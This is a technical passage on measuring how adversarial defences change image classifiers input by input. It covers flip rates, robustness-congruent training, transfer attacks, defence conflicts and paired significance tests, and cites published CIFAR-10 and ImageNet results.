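Most of the vocabulary for such comparisons comes from work on updating models. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined a negative flip as an unaltered input that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong, and a positive flip as the reverse. They were thinking of photo software, where a new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backwards even if total mistakes have fallen. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on about 3% of ImageNet test images.

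Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is an input on which attacks failed against the old model but succeed against the new one. If x′ is the result of attacking the old model on input x, and x″ is the result of attacking the new one, then:

negative flip rate = (number with f_old(x) = y and f_new(x) ≠ y) ÷ N

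robustness negative flip rate = (number with f_old(x′) = y and f_new(x″) ≠ y) ÷ N

The same definitions apply to a defence, with the standard model as "old" and the defended model as "new". In the invented test, the 40 negative flips are the newly wrong images plus the broken ones. The 50 robustness negative flips are the newly vulnerable images plus the same broken ones.

Flips account exactly for the change in average accuracy. Write n(R, F) for the number of inputs that are robust under the standard model and fragile under the defended one, and so on for the other cells, with W for wrong. Then:

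standard robust accuracy = [n(R, R) + n(R, F) + n(R, W)] ÷ N

defended robust accuracy = [n(R, R) + n(F, R) + n(W, R)] ÷ N

The inputs that stay robust appear in both lines, so they cancel when the tester subtracts one from the other:

change in robust accuracy = [n(F, R) + n(W, R)] ÷ N − [n(R, F) + n(R, W)] ÷ N

The first bracket is the robustness positive flips, and the second is the robustness negative flips. In the invented test, 10% minus 5% gives the 5-point gain. For unaltered inputs, the same subtraction is 5% minus 4%, which gives the 1-point gain in clean accuracy. A paper that reports both accuracies therefore needs to report only one flip rate for readers to work out the other.

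### Robustness lost when the average improves

Angioni and colleagues measured these flips for seven published CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, numbered M1 to M7 from least to most robust. They attacked 2,000 test images at an L∞ budget of 8/255, using APGD with the DLR loss and 50 steps, and running the attack separately on each model. They treated every ordered pair of models as an update. The new model is more robust in 21 of the 42 pairs, and all 21 still had robustness negative flips, at rates from 2.5% to 6.3%, averaging 4.4%.

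Some of these updates are shown below, in per cent of the test images. The last column follows from the identity.

| Update | Robust error before | Robust error after | Robustness negative flips | Robustness positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 to M5 | 40.90 | 40.65 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| M3 to M5 | 41.55 | 40.65 | 6.30 | 7.20 |
| M5 to M7 | 40.65 | 36.70 | 4.95 | 8.90 |
| M2 to M7 | 44.05 | 36.70 | 2.50 | 9.85 |

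Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. In the update from M3 to M5, it fell by 0.90 points, or 18 images. 144 images became robust, while 126 stopped being robust, more than a tenth of those M3 had classified correctly under attack. The average hides most of these changes. A statistical test would be needed to tell whether the net gain of 18 images is more than chance.

The 2025 journal version by Angioni and colleagues renames the models C1 to C7 and leaves the CIFAR-10 results unchanged. Its full grid of flip rates can be used to check the arithmetic, because an image that becomes robust in the update from M3 to M5 is a robustness negative flip in the update from M5 to M3. The grid lists 7.25% for that reverse update and the identity gives 7.20%, a difference of one image. For other pairs the difference is as large as seven images. Randomness in the attack could explain these differences,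 which are small compared with the flip rates.

No published work appears to set out all nine cells. Angioni and colleagues come closest, since they report both flip rates and also counted the inputs that fall under both, which are the ones broken outright. These made up less than about 0.03% of inputs in every CIFAR-10 update they examined. Together with the clean results for M3 and M5 (errors of 14.66% and 12.89%, with 3.34% negative flips), this nearly fixes the whole table. If the opposite jump, from wrong to robust, is just as rare, the cells are roughly as follows, in per cent:

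| M3 | M5: robust | M5: fragile | M5: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 52.2 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Fragile | 7.2 | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | 5.1 | 9.6 |

This is an estimate. A clean error of 14.66% can't come from 2,000 images, where every result is a multiple of 0.05%, so the clean figures must cover a larger set than the attacked ones. The general pattern is still believable. Images that change category move between robust and fragile or between fragile and wrong, but almost never between robust and wrong. So an ordinary regression test on clean images would almost never flag the images that lose their robustness.

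The journal version also adds five ImageNet models, tested on 5,000 images at a budget of 4/255. Each of the four successive updates improved both clean and robust accuracy, and robust error fell by 3.4 to 13.1 points. Robustness negative flips still occurred on 2.1% to 2.9% of the images.

A measured flip rate can be too high or too low, whereas measured robust accuracy can only be too high. If the attack misses an adversarial example against the old model, the tester may count a loss of robustness that never happened, because the input was already vulnerable. If it misses one against the new model, a real loss goes uncounted. Angioni and colleagues used one attack with one loss function, so some of the flips they counted may not be real, and some of the images that seemed to stay robust may not have done so.

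### Training a model to avoid flips

Yan and colleagues tried to reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one is right. They call this focal distillation, and it adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (α + β × c) × ½‖z_new − z_old‖²

Here z_new and z_old are the two models' logits, and c is 1 if the old model labels the training image correctly and 0 otherwise. The weight α applies to all images, β applies only to those the old model labels correctly, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

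They tested this by training the same ImageNet network design with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of test images, and the error rate hardly changed (30.29% without it and 30.47% with it). Giving more weight to the images that the old model got right reduced flips only to 5.72%. The best result, 1.70%, came from replacing each model with the average of many networks, but this needed about 16 times as many parameters.

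The method does nothing to preserve robustness. When Angioni and colleagues used it to fine-tune the newer model in each pair on clean images, the newer model lost most of its robustness in some cases. In the update from M2 to M5, clean error fell to 5.35%, while robust error rose from 40.65% to 84.05% and robustness negative flips rose from 5.25% to 40.35%. Measuring only clean accuracy and clean flips would have missed this loss.

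Their own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), applies the idea to attacked images. It starts from the newer model, attacks each training image, and minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

loss = γ × cross-entropy + α × D(new, source) + β × c × D(new, old)

The loss uses the attacked image throughout. D is half the squared distance between two models' logits, and "source" is the newer model before fine-tuning. The α term keeps the model close to the source. The β term pulls it towards the old model, but only when the old model labels the attacked image correctly (c = 1). The three weights add up to 1. Angioni and colleagues chose them to minimise the sum of the two negative flip rates on images kept apart from training. They also tried PCAT, a simpler method that runs focal distillation on attacked images without a source model.

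They compared the methods on ten CIFAR-10 updates in which the newer model was better on both averages and had robustness negative flips above 3%. The mean results in per cent are:

| Method | Clean error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 12.1 | 2.9 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| Focal distillation | 7.4 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 16.0 |
| PCAT | 9.5 | 1.7 | 43.6 | 7.1 |
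| RCAT | 10.4 | 1.9 | 39.5 | 4.7 |

RCAT cut clean negative flips by about a third with almost no loss of robustness, which neither of the other methods did. It had little effect on robustness negative flips. Their mean rate fell by 0.18 points, or about four images in 2,000, and the rate rose in three of the ten updates. For M3 to M5 it fell from 6.30% to 6.00%, a smaller change than the standard deviation of about 0.5 points that Angioni and colleagues estimate for a single flip rate.

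The ImageNet results are better. RCAT lowered the rate in all four updates, from an average of 2.44% to 1.88%, and robust error fell by 1.4 points. (The paper's summary table gives slightly larger improvements than its individual results do.) The rate also stayed at or below about 2% when the researchers applied RCAT to the four updates in sequence, starting each update from the model produced by the previous one.

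One possible reason for the weak effect on CIFAR-10 is the condition on the β term. The training procedure generates each attacked image against the new model, then checks whether the old model classifies it correctly. The old model can pass this check even when an attack generated against the old model would succeed on the same input. The penalty therefore also pulls the new model towards the old one on inputs where the old one wasn't robust.

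Angioni and colleagues also proved that adding such a constraint doesn't slow the statistical rate of learning. With n training examples, the gap to the best model that satisfies the constraint still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This result concerns large samples and doesn't limit the number of flips in any particular update. In the 2024 version, they say that RCAT reduces the loss of robustness but doesn't prevent it, and that their experiments cover only image classifiers.

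### When the standard model has no robustness to lose

All the models in these updates were already hardened against attack. Many defence tests use an undefended network as the baseline, and then the worst-case table can't show any loss of robustness at all. Every robustness negative flip lies in the top row of the nine-cell table, so:

robustness negative flip rate = [n(R, F) + n(R, W)] ÷ N ≤ [n(R, R) + n(R, F) + n(R, W)] ÷ N = standard robust accuracy

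The rate also can't exceed the defended model's robust error, since the defended model fails on every input counted as a flip. If a strong white-box attack leaves the standard model with a robust accuracy of 0%, the top row is empty and there are no robustness negative flips for any defence, even one that makes the model worse in every way the attack doesn't measure.

For example, suppose a test has 100 images and two kinds of attack:

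| Attack | Standard model robust on | Defended model robust on | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Rotation | 90 | 65 | −25 |
| Per-example worst case | 0 | 40 | +40 |

The worst-case table contains 40 positive flips and no negative ones. The identity implies that the table for rotation alone contains at least 25 robustness negative flips. The tester can see these flips only by making a separate joined table for each attack family.

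Those 25 images don't matter to an attacker with full access, who could already fool the standard model on all 100. They do matter if some attackers can only rotate a photograph, because for those attackers the defence has raised the number of images on which the model fails from 10 to 35. Whether a loss in one family of attacks counts against a defence therefore depends on the threat model, which the tester should settle before looking at the tables.

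Even when results are split by attack family, the standard model may classify too few attacked inputs correctly for many losses to appear. Tramèr and Boneh's undefended digit network did best under L1 attacks, where it classified 12.4% of the images correctly, so a defended model could show a loss on at most 12.4% of them. Repeating the test at smaller attack budgets, where the standard model still withstands many attacks, allows more losses to appear.

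It also helps to divide the negative flip rate, as Yan and colleagues do, by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. That expected rate is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For robustness, the update from M3 to M5 has an expected rate of 58.45% × 40.65% = 23.8%. The measured rate of 6.30% is about a quarter of that, so the two models fail on many of the same images.

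A tester can also empty the top row by accident, by discarding every image on which the attack failed against the undefended model. These are the only images on which a defence could have lost robustness. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences, made altered images on an undefended model and tested the defences only on those that fooled it. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected that this filter makes attacks impossible to compare. Against an adversarially trained network, a one-step attack succeeded on 39% of 134 images and a much stronger iterated version on only 16.3% of 1,000. The one-step attack therefore looked stronger, although it succeeded about 52 times and the iterated attack about 163 times.

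### Re-running the attack or reusing its output

The tester can run the attack separately on each model, or make one set of altered images, usually on the standard model, and give it to both. DEEPSEC reused its images in the second way. Carlini pointed out that the platform was presented as measuring white-box robustness but measured only how well attacks transferred from an undefended model.

Reusing adversarial examples made on the standard model nearly always makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Mixup Inference* (2019), which introduced the image-blending defence mentioned earlier, calls an attacker "oblivious" if they make adversarial examples on the unprotected classifier without knowing that a defence exists. A joined table would show a net repair of 20.9% of the inputs against that attacker, about 14.5% against the original adaptive attack, and only 1.4% against the stronger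 one in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

The comparison can even reverse depending on which model the images come from. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on a large collection of published models. For CIFAR-10, they made altered images on a few models and gave them to 12 other undefended models and 66 other defended ones. These are the average error rates with AutoAttack, in per cent:

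| Source of the altered images | Undefended models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98 | 12.28 |
| Undefended models | 96.57 | 13.87 |
| A defended model of median robustness | 16.55 | 25.05 |

The defences seem to solve the problem almost completely when the altered images come from undefended models, but when the images come from a defended model, the defended models make more mistakes than the undefended ones. In the second case, the flip identity implies that replacing an undefended model with a defended one produces negative flips on at least 8.5% of the altered images, averaged over all the pairs. The usual loss of clean accuracy accounts for 6.3 points of this, and the rest is extra damage from the attack. A test that used only images from undefended models would not have shown this extra damage, nor would a white-box table if the attack left the undefended models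 with no robust accuracy.

The reversal occurred for only five of the nine attacks. The clearest exception was LGV, which continues to train the source model before attacking it and may undo its defence. LGV images from the median defended model fooled undefended models 91.89% of the time and defended ones 18.65%. On ImageNet, AutoAttack images from a defended model produced error rates of 28.68% on undefended models and 33.09% on defended ones, but most of that gap existed before the attack.

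Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks generally work better when the source and target models are either both defended or both undefended. Earlier comparisons of these attacks had used only undefended sources. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended source raised the error rate by 4.61 points, and the best from a defended source raised it by 17.19. The defended source's degree of robustness made little difference. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which compared 36 network designs with identical adversarial training, also found that such training can make a model a better source of transferable attacks.

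For the main comparison, the tester should re-run the attack on each model, adapting it where the defence requires. Carlini and colleagues recommend also attacking a similar undefended model to confirm that the attack works. Results for reused images belong in two separate tables. One covers images made by attacking the standard model, which represent an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or who has a stock of files that worked before it was introduced. The other covers images made by attacking a defended model, which represent an attacker who knows that a defence exists and has trained something like it. One advantage of reuse is that both models receive exactly the same image, so a difference between their answers can't arise because the search for an adversarial image happened to go better on one model.

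Re-running an attack on each model is easy to confuse with reusing old adversarial examples. The 2024 paper by Angioni and colleagues defines robustness negative flips with a formula that re-runs the attack on each model, but parts of its text describe them as old adversarial examples that start to work. The journal version corrects this description to inputs for which nobody had found an adversarial example before the update.

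Testers can also catch some false flips by swapping altered images between the models. When an attack fools the defended model on an input where the standard model seemed to withstand attack, the tester can give the same altered image to the standard model. If that model is fooled too, the input was never robust and should move from "newly vulnerable" to "still fragile". Testing the defended model on images that fooled the standard model finds inputs that only appear to be repaired. Each check takes one extra prediction per image, and any altered image within the budget that fools a model is valid evidence against it, whichever model the image was made to attack.

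## Weaknesses that defences have been found to create

A defence has created a weakness only if the defended model does worse than the standard model on the same task. Many results that sound like harm don't meet this condition. In some, the defended model does no better than the standard model, or does worse than a milder version of the same defence but still better than no defence. Even when the defended model scores worse than the standard model, there may be an ordinary explanation. The defended model may make more mistakes on unaltered inputs, the attack may exceed the budget used in training, or a weak attack may give one of the two models a misleading score.

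The crossed table can show losses against other attack types and in specific classes if the tester makes a separate table for each. But because it contains only two models' labels, it can't show damage to a model's stated confidence, to other people's models or to other protections in the same model.

### Too much hardening against one attack

A graph in OpenAI's announcement of the 2019 tests by Kang and colleagues shows how accuracy changed as L∞ training got stronger. Accuracy first improved under both L∞ and L1 attacks. Further strengthening left it about the same under the L∞ attack but lowered it under the L1 attack.

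The announcement gives no numbers for this graph, but the paper by Kang and colleagues reports a similar pattern for other attacks. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 100 ImageNet classes. UAR scores a network on an attack relative to a network trained for that attack, and mUAR is the mean UAR over six unforeseen attacks.

| L∞ training budget (brightness steps) | Clean accuracy | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
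|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Every hardened network beats the undefended one on all three robustness scores. The harm appears only in comparison with milder training, so a tester who joined only the tables for the undefended and most hardened networks would see a net gain. To find the harm, the tester has to add a milder version of the defence as a second baseline in the table for each attack type.

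Lower clean accuracy explains part of the decline. Between budgets of 4 and 32, clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 70.8%. If the attacks had kept the same success rate, the L2 score would have fallen in proportion, from 73.6 to about 62, and mUAR from 42.3 to about 36. They fell to 41.9 and 31.8. The loss of clean accuracy therefore accounts for over half of the drop in mUAR but only about a third of the drop for L2. Low clean accuracy also doesn't always mean poor robustness to other attacks. A network trained against large L2 changes had a clean accuracy of only 68.3% but an mUAR of 50.5.

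Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, found another such case with elastic warping, which shifts parts of an image slightly. Across 32 attacks of five types, training against strong warping generally raised accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under the L∞, L2, L1 and JPEG attacks. They tested each attack at many sizes to guard against unequal budgets, and drew only conclusions that held across the range. They showed that a deliberately biased choice of sizes could make the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were.

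All these attacks used gradients, so they could have missed some harm. In Tramèr and Boneh's digit networks, L∞ training masked the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks use. Testing the most hardened networks with a gradient-free attack would help to show how large the losses are.

Some trade-offs between attack types may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in their artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones, resistance to L∞ noise and resistance to small rotations and shifts are nearly mutually exclusive. Here the features form a grid. A model that relies on the strong feature withstands noise, but an attacker can move that feature and hide it among the others. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the feature can end up in any of 49 positions. A model that ignores all 49 must rely on the weak features, which noise can overturn.

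### Robustness that carries over to new attacks

The same experiments are also good evidence that defences can help against attacks they weren't trained on. L2 training at a moderate budget raised mUAR from 14.0 to 46.8 and lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points. According to Kang and colleagues, the best L2-trained network improved substantially on every unforeseen attack except fog. The attacks it improved on included warping, snow and striped noise, which look nothing like L2 noise. Against fog, the defence mostly failed to help rather than doing harm.

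Some gains don't require adversarial examples. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without the usual loss of clean accuracy, which rose from 94.2% to 95.1%. The network's score rose from 11.9 to 24.7 against the snow attack but stayed at 1.8 against the JPEG attack. Training a larger network on about a billion images had a smaller effect, raising mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0.

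### Too little training data

When training images are scarce, adversarially trained networks can also make more errors than ordinary ones under the attack used to train them. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found this with attacks that hide part of the object or make it harder to see. They placed a black 2-by-2-pixel square on CIFAR-10 images, and blurred, darkened or brightened the bird in photographs of land and water birds. For the lighting attack on birds, adversarial training did worse than standard training with fewer than about 200 training images. With more images, adversarial training helped.

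The workshop version of *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* reports that, in a test with 20 training images, the error rate under the lighting attack was 33.5% with adversarial training and 29.1% with standard training. The researchers stopped both kinds of training at the point where each did best under attack on a separate set of images.

Neither unequal budgets nor weak attacks can explain this result. Training and testing used the same type and size of change. At test time, the researchers tried every position of the square, every level of blur and 65 levels of brightness, so they could hardly have missed a successful attack. Lower clean accuracy does explain it, and Clarysse and colleagues show how. An attacked input ends up wrong only if the model was already wrong or the attack changed its prediction, so:

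robust error ≤ clean error + prediction-change rate

Adversarial training made predictions slightly harder to change, but it raised clean error by more.

They proved that this happens in a simple model. Each input has one useful number and many random ones. The useful number is +r/2 for one label and −r/2 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε. The random numbers have standard deviation σ. The classifier takes a weighted sum of all the numbers, using the weights that separate the two labels' training examples by the widest possible margin. Each input has more random numbers than there are training examples, so the random numbers alone can separate the examples with a margin of γ.

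During adversarial training, the attack moves the useful numbers of the two labels closer together. They then separate the examples less well, so the classifier relies more on the random numbers, which are worthless for new inputs. The result is:

robust error = Φ(−(r/2 − ε_train) × (r/2 − ε_test) ÷ (σ × γ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting ε_test to zero gives the clean error. With 50 training examples, 1,000 numbers per input, r = 6, σ = 1 and an attack of size 2.5, γ is about 4.5, and the theory gives roughly these rates:

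| Training | Clean error | Predictions changed by the attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| Adversarial | 37% | 21% | 48% |

The attack success rate falls from 35% to 17%, which hides the harm. The crossed table would show it, because many images would move into the column for those that the defended model gets wrong without any attack.

In adversarial training with 500 CIFAR-10 images, searching more positions for the most damaging square raised the error rate under attack. These results concern very small datasets and attacks that remove information about the object, so they don't show that adversarial training raises this error rate when the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images is used.

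### Uneven effects across classes

A defence can cost some classes far more than others. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same network after ten rounds of adversarial training on ImageNet. They used PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. They also tested a version with label augmentation, which gives the network extra outputs for the kind of change made to an image. The standard deviations show how much error rates differ between the 1,000 classes. All figures are percentages:

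| Training | Mean clean error | Standard deviation | Mean error under PGD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.87 | 15.65 | 94.06 | 4.71 |
| Adversarial | 32.17 | 17.78 | 70.32 | 15.77 |
| Adversarial with label augmentation | 26.69 | 16.76 | 32.70 | 15.33 |

On clean images, adversarial training raised the average error by 11 points and widened the gap in error between classes. The gap was also wider under PGD, but there it arose because adversarial training helped some classes more than others. The standard network's gap under PGD was small mainly because it misclassified almost every image, whatever its class.

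The lower average accuracy may explain most of the wider gap on clean images. If the mean error rate is p, the standard deviation across classes can't exceed √(p × (1 − p)), and this limit rises as p approaches one half. The standard deviation is 39% of its limit for the standard network and 38% for the adversarially trained one, so by this measure the classes didn't become more unequal. With corrected test labels, the percentage rises slightly with adversarial training, from 32% to 34%. The adversarially trained network made more mistakes, but the evidence that the defence harmed particular classes more than others is weak.

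The tester also needs a crossed table for each true label, because a standard deviation doesn't identify which classes got worse. ImageNet's usual test set has only 50 images per class, so one image changes a class's error rate by two percentage points. Grouping related classes in advance, such as all traffic signs or all malicious programs, gives steadier figures.

The result for label augmentation under PGD looks too good. The attack added only six percentage points to the clean error rate, compared with 38 for ordinary adversarial training. The network with a spare output for every label showed that extra outputs can mislead an attack. Amerehi and Healy tested only with PGD, so a gradient-free or adaptive attack might find many more errors.

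Their adversarially trained network also did worse on ordinary image damage, such as heavy compression. Its mean error over 15 types of damage was 71.4%, compared with 58.1% for the standard network. Most of that 13.3-point gap was also present on undamaged images.

### Damage to the model's stated confidence

Many systems use a model's confidence as well as its label, for example by sending uncertain cases to a person. Without changing the label, an attacker can overload such a system by making easy cases look uncertain, or get it to accept a bad input by making the model confident about that input.

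In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tested this with Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many plausible values of their weights with the aim of estimating uncertainty better. One attack, the entropy attack, is designed to make the network as uncertain as possible. Another uses half its steps to cause errors and half to cause uncertainty. The researchers measured the quality of the predicted probabilities using log loss (average cross-entropy loss), where lower is better.

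On handwritten digits with an L2 budget of 2, the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarially trained | Log loss, standard | Log loss, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 87% | 0.12 | 2.82 |
| One-step | 32% | 44% | 6.95 | 7.68 |
| PGD | 6% | 14% | 16.33 | 14.90 |
| Errors and uncertainty | 53% | 60% | 3.02 | 5.54 |
| Entropy | 89% | 79% | 0.41 | 3.24 |

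The defended network gave more correct labels but worse probabilities under both the one-step attack and the combined attack. A crossed table would show a net gain in both cases. To find the harm, the tester has to record the probability that each model gives the true label for every input, and include an attack aimed at confidence.

The entropy attack did about the same damage to both networks. It cut accuracy by 7 points for the standard network and 8 for the defended one, and raised log loss by 0.29 and 0.42 respectively. Most of the difference between the networks existed before the attack. On clean images, the defended network misclassified 13% of the digits, evidently many of them with very high confidence. If those errors accounted for the whole log loss of 2.82, their average loss would be about 22, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a billion for the true label.

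Poor training is another plausible explanation. Tramèr and Boneh's digit network, also trained against L2 attacks with a budget of 2, kept 98.5% clean accuracy. It wasn't Bayesian, so the comparison is imperfect, but 87% is very low for this dataset. Arce and colleagues were also presenting their own methods as improvements on adversarial training. One of these, which adds random noise to the attacked training images, kept clean accuracy at 96% and reached 67% under PGD, so training on attacked inputs doesn't inevitably cause this harm.

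Another of their methods also improved robustness to an attack that wasn't used in training. They trained a network on an equal mix of clean images and images altered by a second neural network. Accuracy under PGD, the new attack, rose from 6% to 60%, and clean accuracy stayed at 96%.

The harm didn't extend to the regression tests, in which networks predicted wine quality and the energy use of buildings. Ordinary adversarial training gave smaller errors and lower log loss than the standard network under all four attacks on both datasets. For wine under PGD, it reduced the typical error from 15.2 to 6.5, which was still far above the standard network's 0.75 without an attack.

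### Attacks on other people's models

A defended model can also put systems that its developer doesn't run at risk, because attackers can use it as the source for transfer attacks. In the experiments behind *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the researchers made altered images on four small network designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They then gave the images to eight larger designs, again in both versions. The table shows the larger networks' average accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet images:

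| Source of the altered images | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks from adversarially trained sources did more damage to both kinds of target. The targets' clean accuracy can't explain this, because the targets are the same within each column. The budgets are a bigger concern, because the researchers trained the defended networks against changes of up to 2 brightness steps but attacked with 16. The results therefore describe lightly defended networks facing very large changes. The comparison also used only one attack method.

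Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite for undefended targets, using smaller budgets of 8 steps for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. On average, undefended sources lowered the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 models by 49.2 points more than the best defended source did. On ImageNet, the difference was 25.1 points. The only finding the two studies share is that defended sources work better against defended targets.

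The strength of the defence may explain the disagreement. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) takes its title from the idea that slightly hardened networks make better sources of attacks on other networks. It also shows that other changes in training can make a network a worse source. At a budget of 8/255, attacks made on an ordinary network fooled a ResNet-50 79.9% of the time, compared with 31.3% for attacks made on a network trained on strongly blended pairs of images.

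*Defense That Attacks* offers a possible explanation for the effect. Its maps of which pixels influence a prediction show that an adversarially trained network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while a standard one relied more on feather texture and background. If defended networks share such features, an attack on one is likely to work on another. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few example images.

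A crossed table of the standard and defended models can't show this harm, since the errors occur in a third model. The tester can instead attack the standard and defended models separately, give both sets of images to the same outside models and compare the errors. Releasing one more defended model may add little to the danger, since attackers can already download dozens from RobustBench or train their own.

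### Conflicts between defences

Developers often want to protect a model against several risks at once, but one defence can undo another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) surveys such combinations and identifies two main causes of conflict. The later defence may remove a weakness that the earlier one depends on, or it may overwrite changes that the earlier one made.

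Watermarking is an example of the first cause. The owner of a model trains it to give unusual answers to a few marked inputs, so that they can recognise a stolen copy. The watermark works like a backdoor, and adversarial training suppresses the influence of backdoors. A crossed table of ordinary test inputs wouldn't show this problem, because it leaves out the marked inputs. The tester therefore has to check the watermark before and after adding the defence. If accuracy on the marked inputs falls much further than clean accuracy, a general loss of accuracy can't fully explain the drop.

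Some watermarks survive adversarial training. For example, the marked inputs can be adversarial examples with a larger perturbation budget than the one used in training. Some methods of identifying stolen models also keep working, and defences against altered inputs can support defences against tampered training data.

One simple rule is that two defences are compatible if they act at different stages, such as before and during training. Duddu and colleagues tested this rule on 30 previously unstudied combinations. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to compatible and conflicting pairs, was 36%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Their own method, which looks directly for the causes of conflict, scored 86%. It can help a developer decide which combinations to try, but about one prediction in seven is wrong, so it doesn't replace measuring each protection in the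 finished model.

Even two versions of the same defence can conflict. In Kang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a network trained only against large L1 changes had a UAR of 87 for L1 and 59 for L∞. When they trained on whichever attack, L1 or L∞, raised the loss more, the scores fell to 62 and 44. Adding L∞ attacks to the training made the network less robust even to L∞ attacks. Kang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for these two networks, so a general loss of accuracy could explain the drop. Against L∞ attacks, both networks still scored far above the undefended network's 7.3.

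## Carrying out the comparison and judging its uncertainty

The procedure below combines the 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues with the input-by-input tables from work on model updates. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

### The steps in order

1. Before running anything on the test inputs, write down the threat model, the budgets, the attacks, the scoring rule and the comparisons that will decide the verdict. This keeps the tester from picking whichever budget or attack gives the preferred answer, and it costs no computing time. Adaptive attacks often come later, once the tester understands the defence, so the plan should allow for additions. Any new attack runs on both models, and no attack leaves the set because of its results.
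2. Match the standard model to the defended one in architecture, training data and training effort. Otherwise the defence may get credit for a longer training run. This often means training the standard model again.
3. Check on a small sample that each attack works, using planted examples and the other signs of masking. Also double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, it needed more steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries.
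4. Run every attack on every test input for both models, including inputs that a model already gets wrong or that another attack has already broken. Skipping them saves time but leaves gaps in the tables for individual attacks. This is usually the most expensive step. At 5,000 queries per image, Square Attack alone needs 100 million predictions for two models and 10,000 images. A tester who can't afford that should draw a smaller random sample of inputs in advance.
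5. Save each model's predictions and the altered images. Other people can then check that the changes stay within the budget, and the tester can try each altered image on the other model. As unrounded 32-bit numbers, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images take up about 123 megabytes per attack and model.
6. Build a joined table for each attack and one for the per-example worst case, split by true label where some mistakes matter more than others. A gain against one attack then can't hide a loss against another. The computing cost is negligible.
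7. Report every cell, including the empty ones, so that nobody has to trust the tester's selection.

Researchers often neglect the second step. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, reviewed 30 software-engineering papers on testing neural networks. Nine trained a model further on newly generated inputs, and seven of those didn't check whether extra training on the old data would have helped as much. Of the fourteen that trained their own models, twelve either didn't tune the training settings or didn't mention doing so. These papers weren't mainly about defences, but adversarial training is open to the same mistake.

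The remedy is to train the standard model for the same number of extra passes through the original data, with the same image edits such as cropping and rotation. But a pass of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary pass, so the tester has to say whether they matched the number of passes or the amount of computation.

### Testing the net change

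Both models see the same images, and some images are hard for any model. A test that treats the two scores as coming from separate samples ignores this and overstates the uncertainty. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the standard choice for paired results is McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs on which the two models differ:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

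For robustness, b is the number of negative flips and c is the number of positive flips. If the two models were equally robust on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability, under the same assumption, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed.

Here is the test applied to three of the CIFAR-10 updates that Angioni and colleagues measured on 2,000 images:

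| Update | Gain in robust accuracy | Negative flips (b) | Positive flips (c) | Statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 to M5 | 0.25 points | 109 | 114 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| M3 to M5 | 0.90 points | 126 | 144 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| M5 to M7 | 3.95 points | 99 | 178 | 22.5 | 0.000002 |

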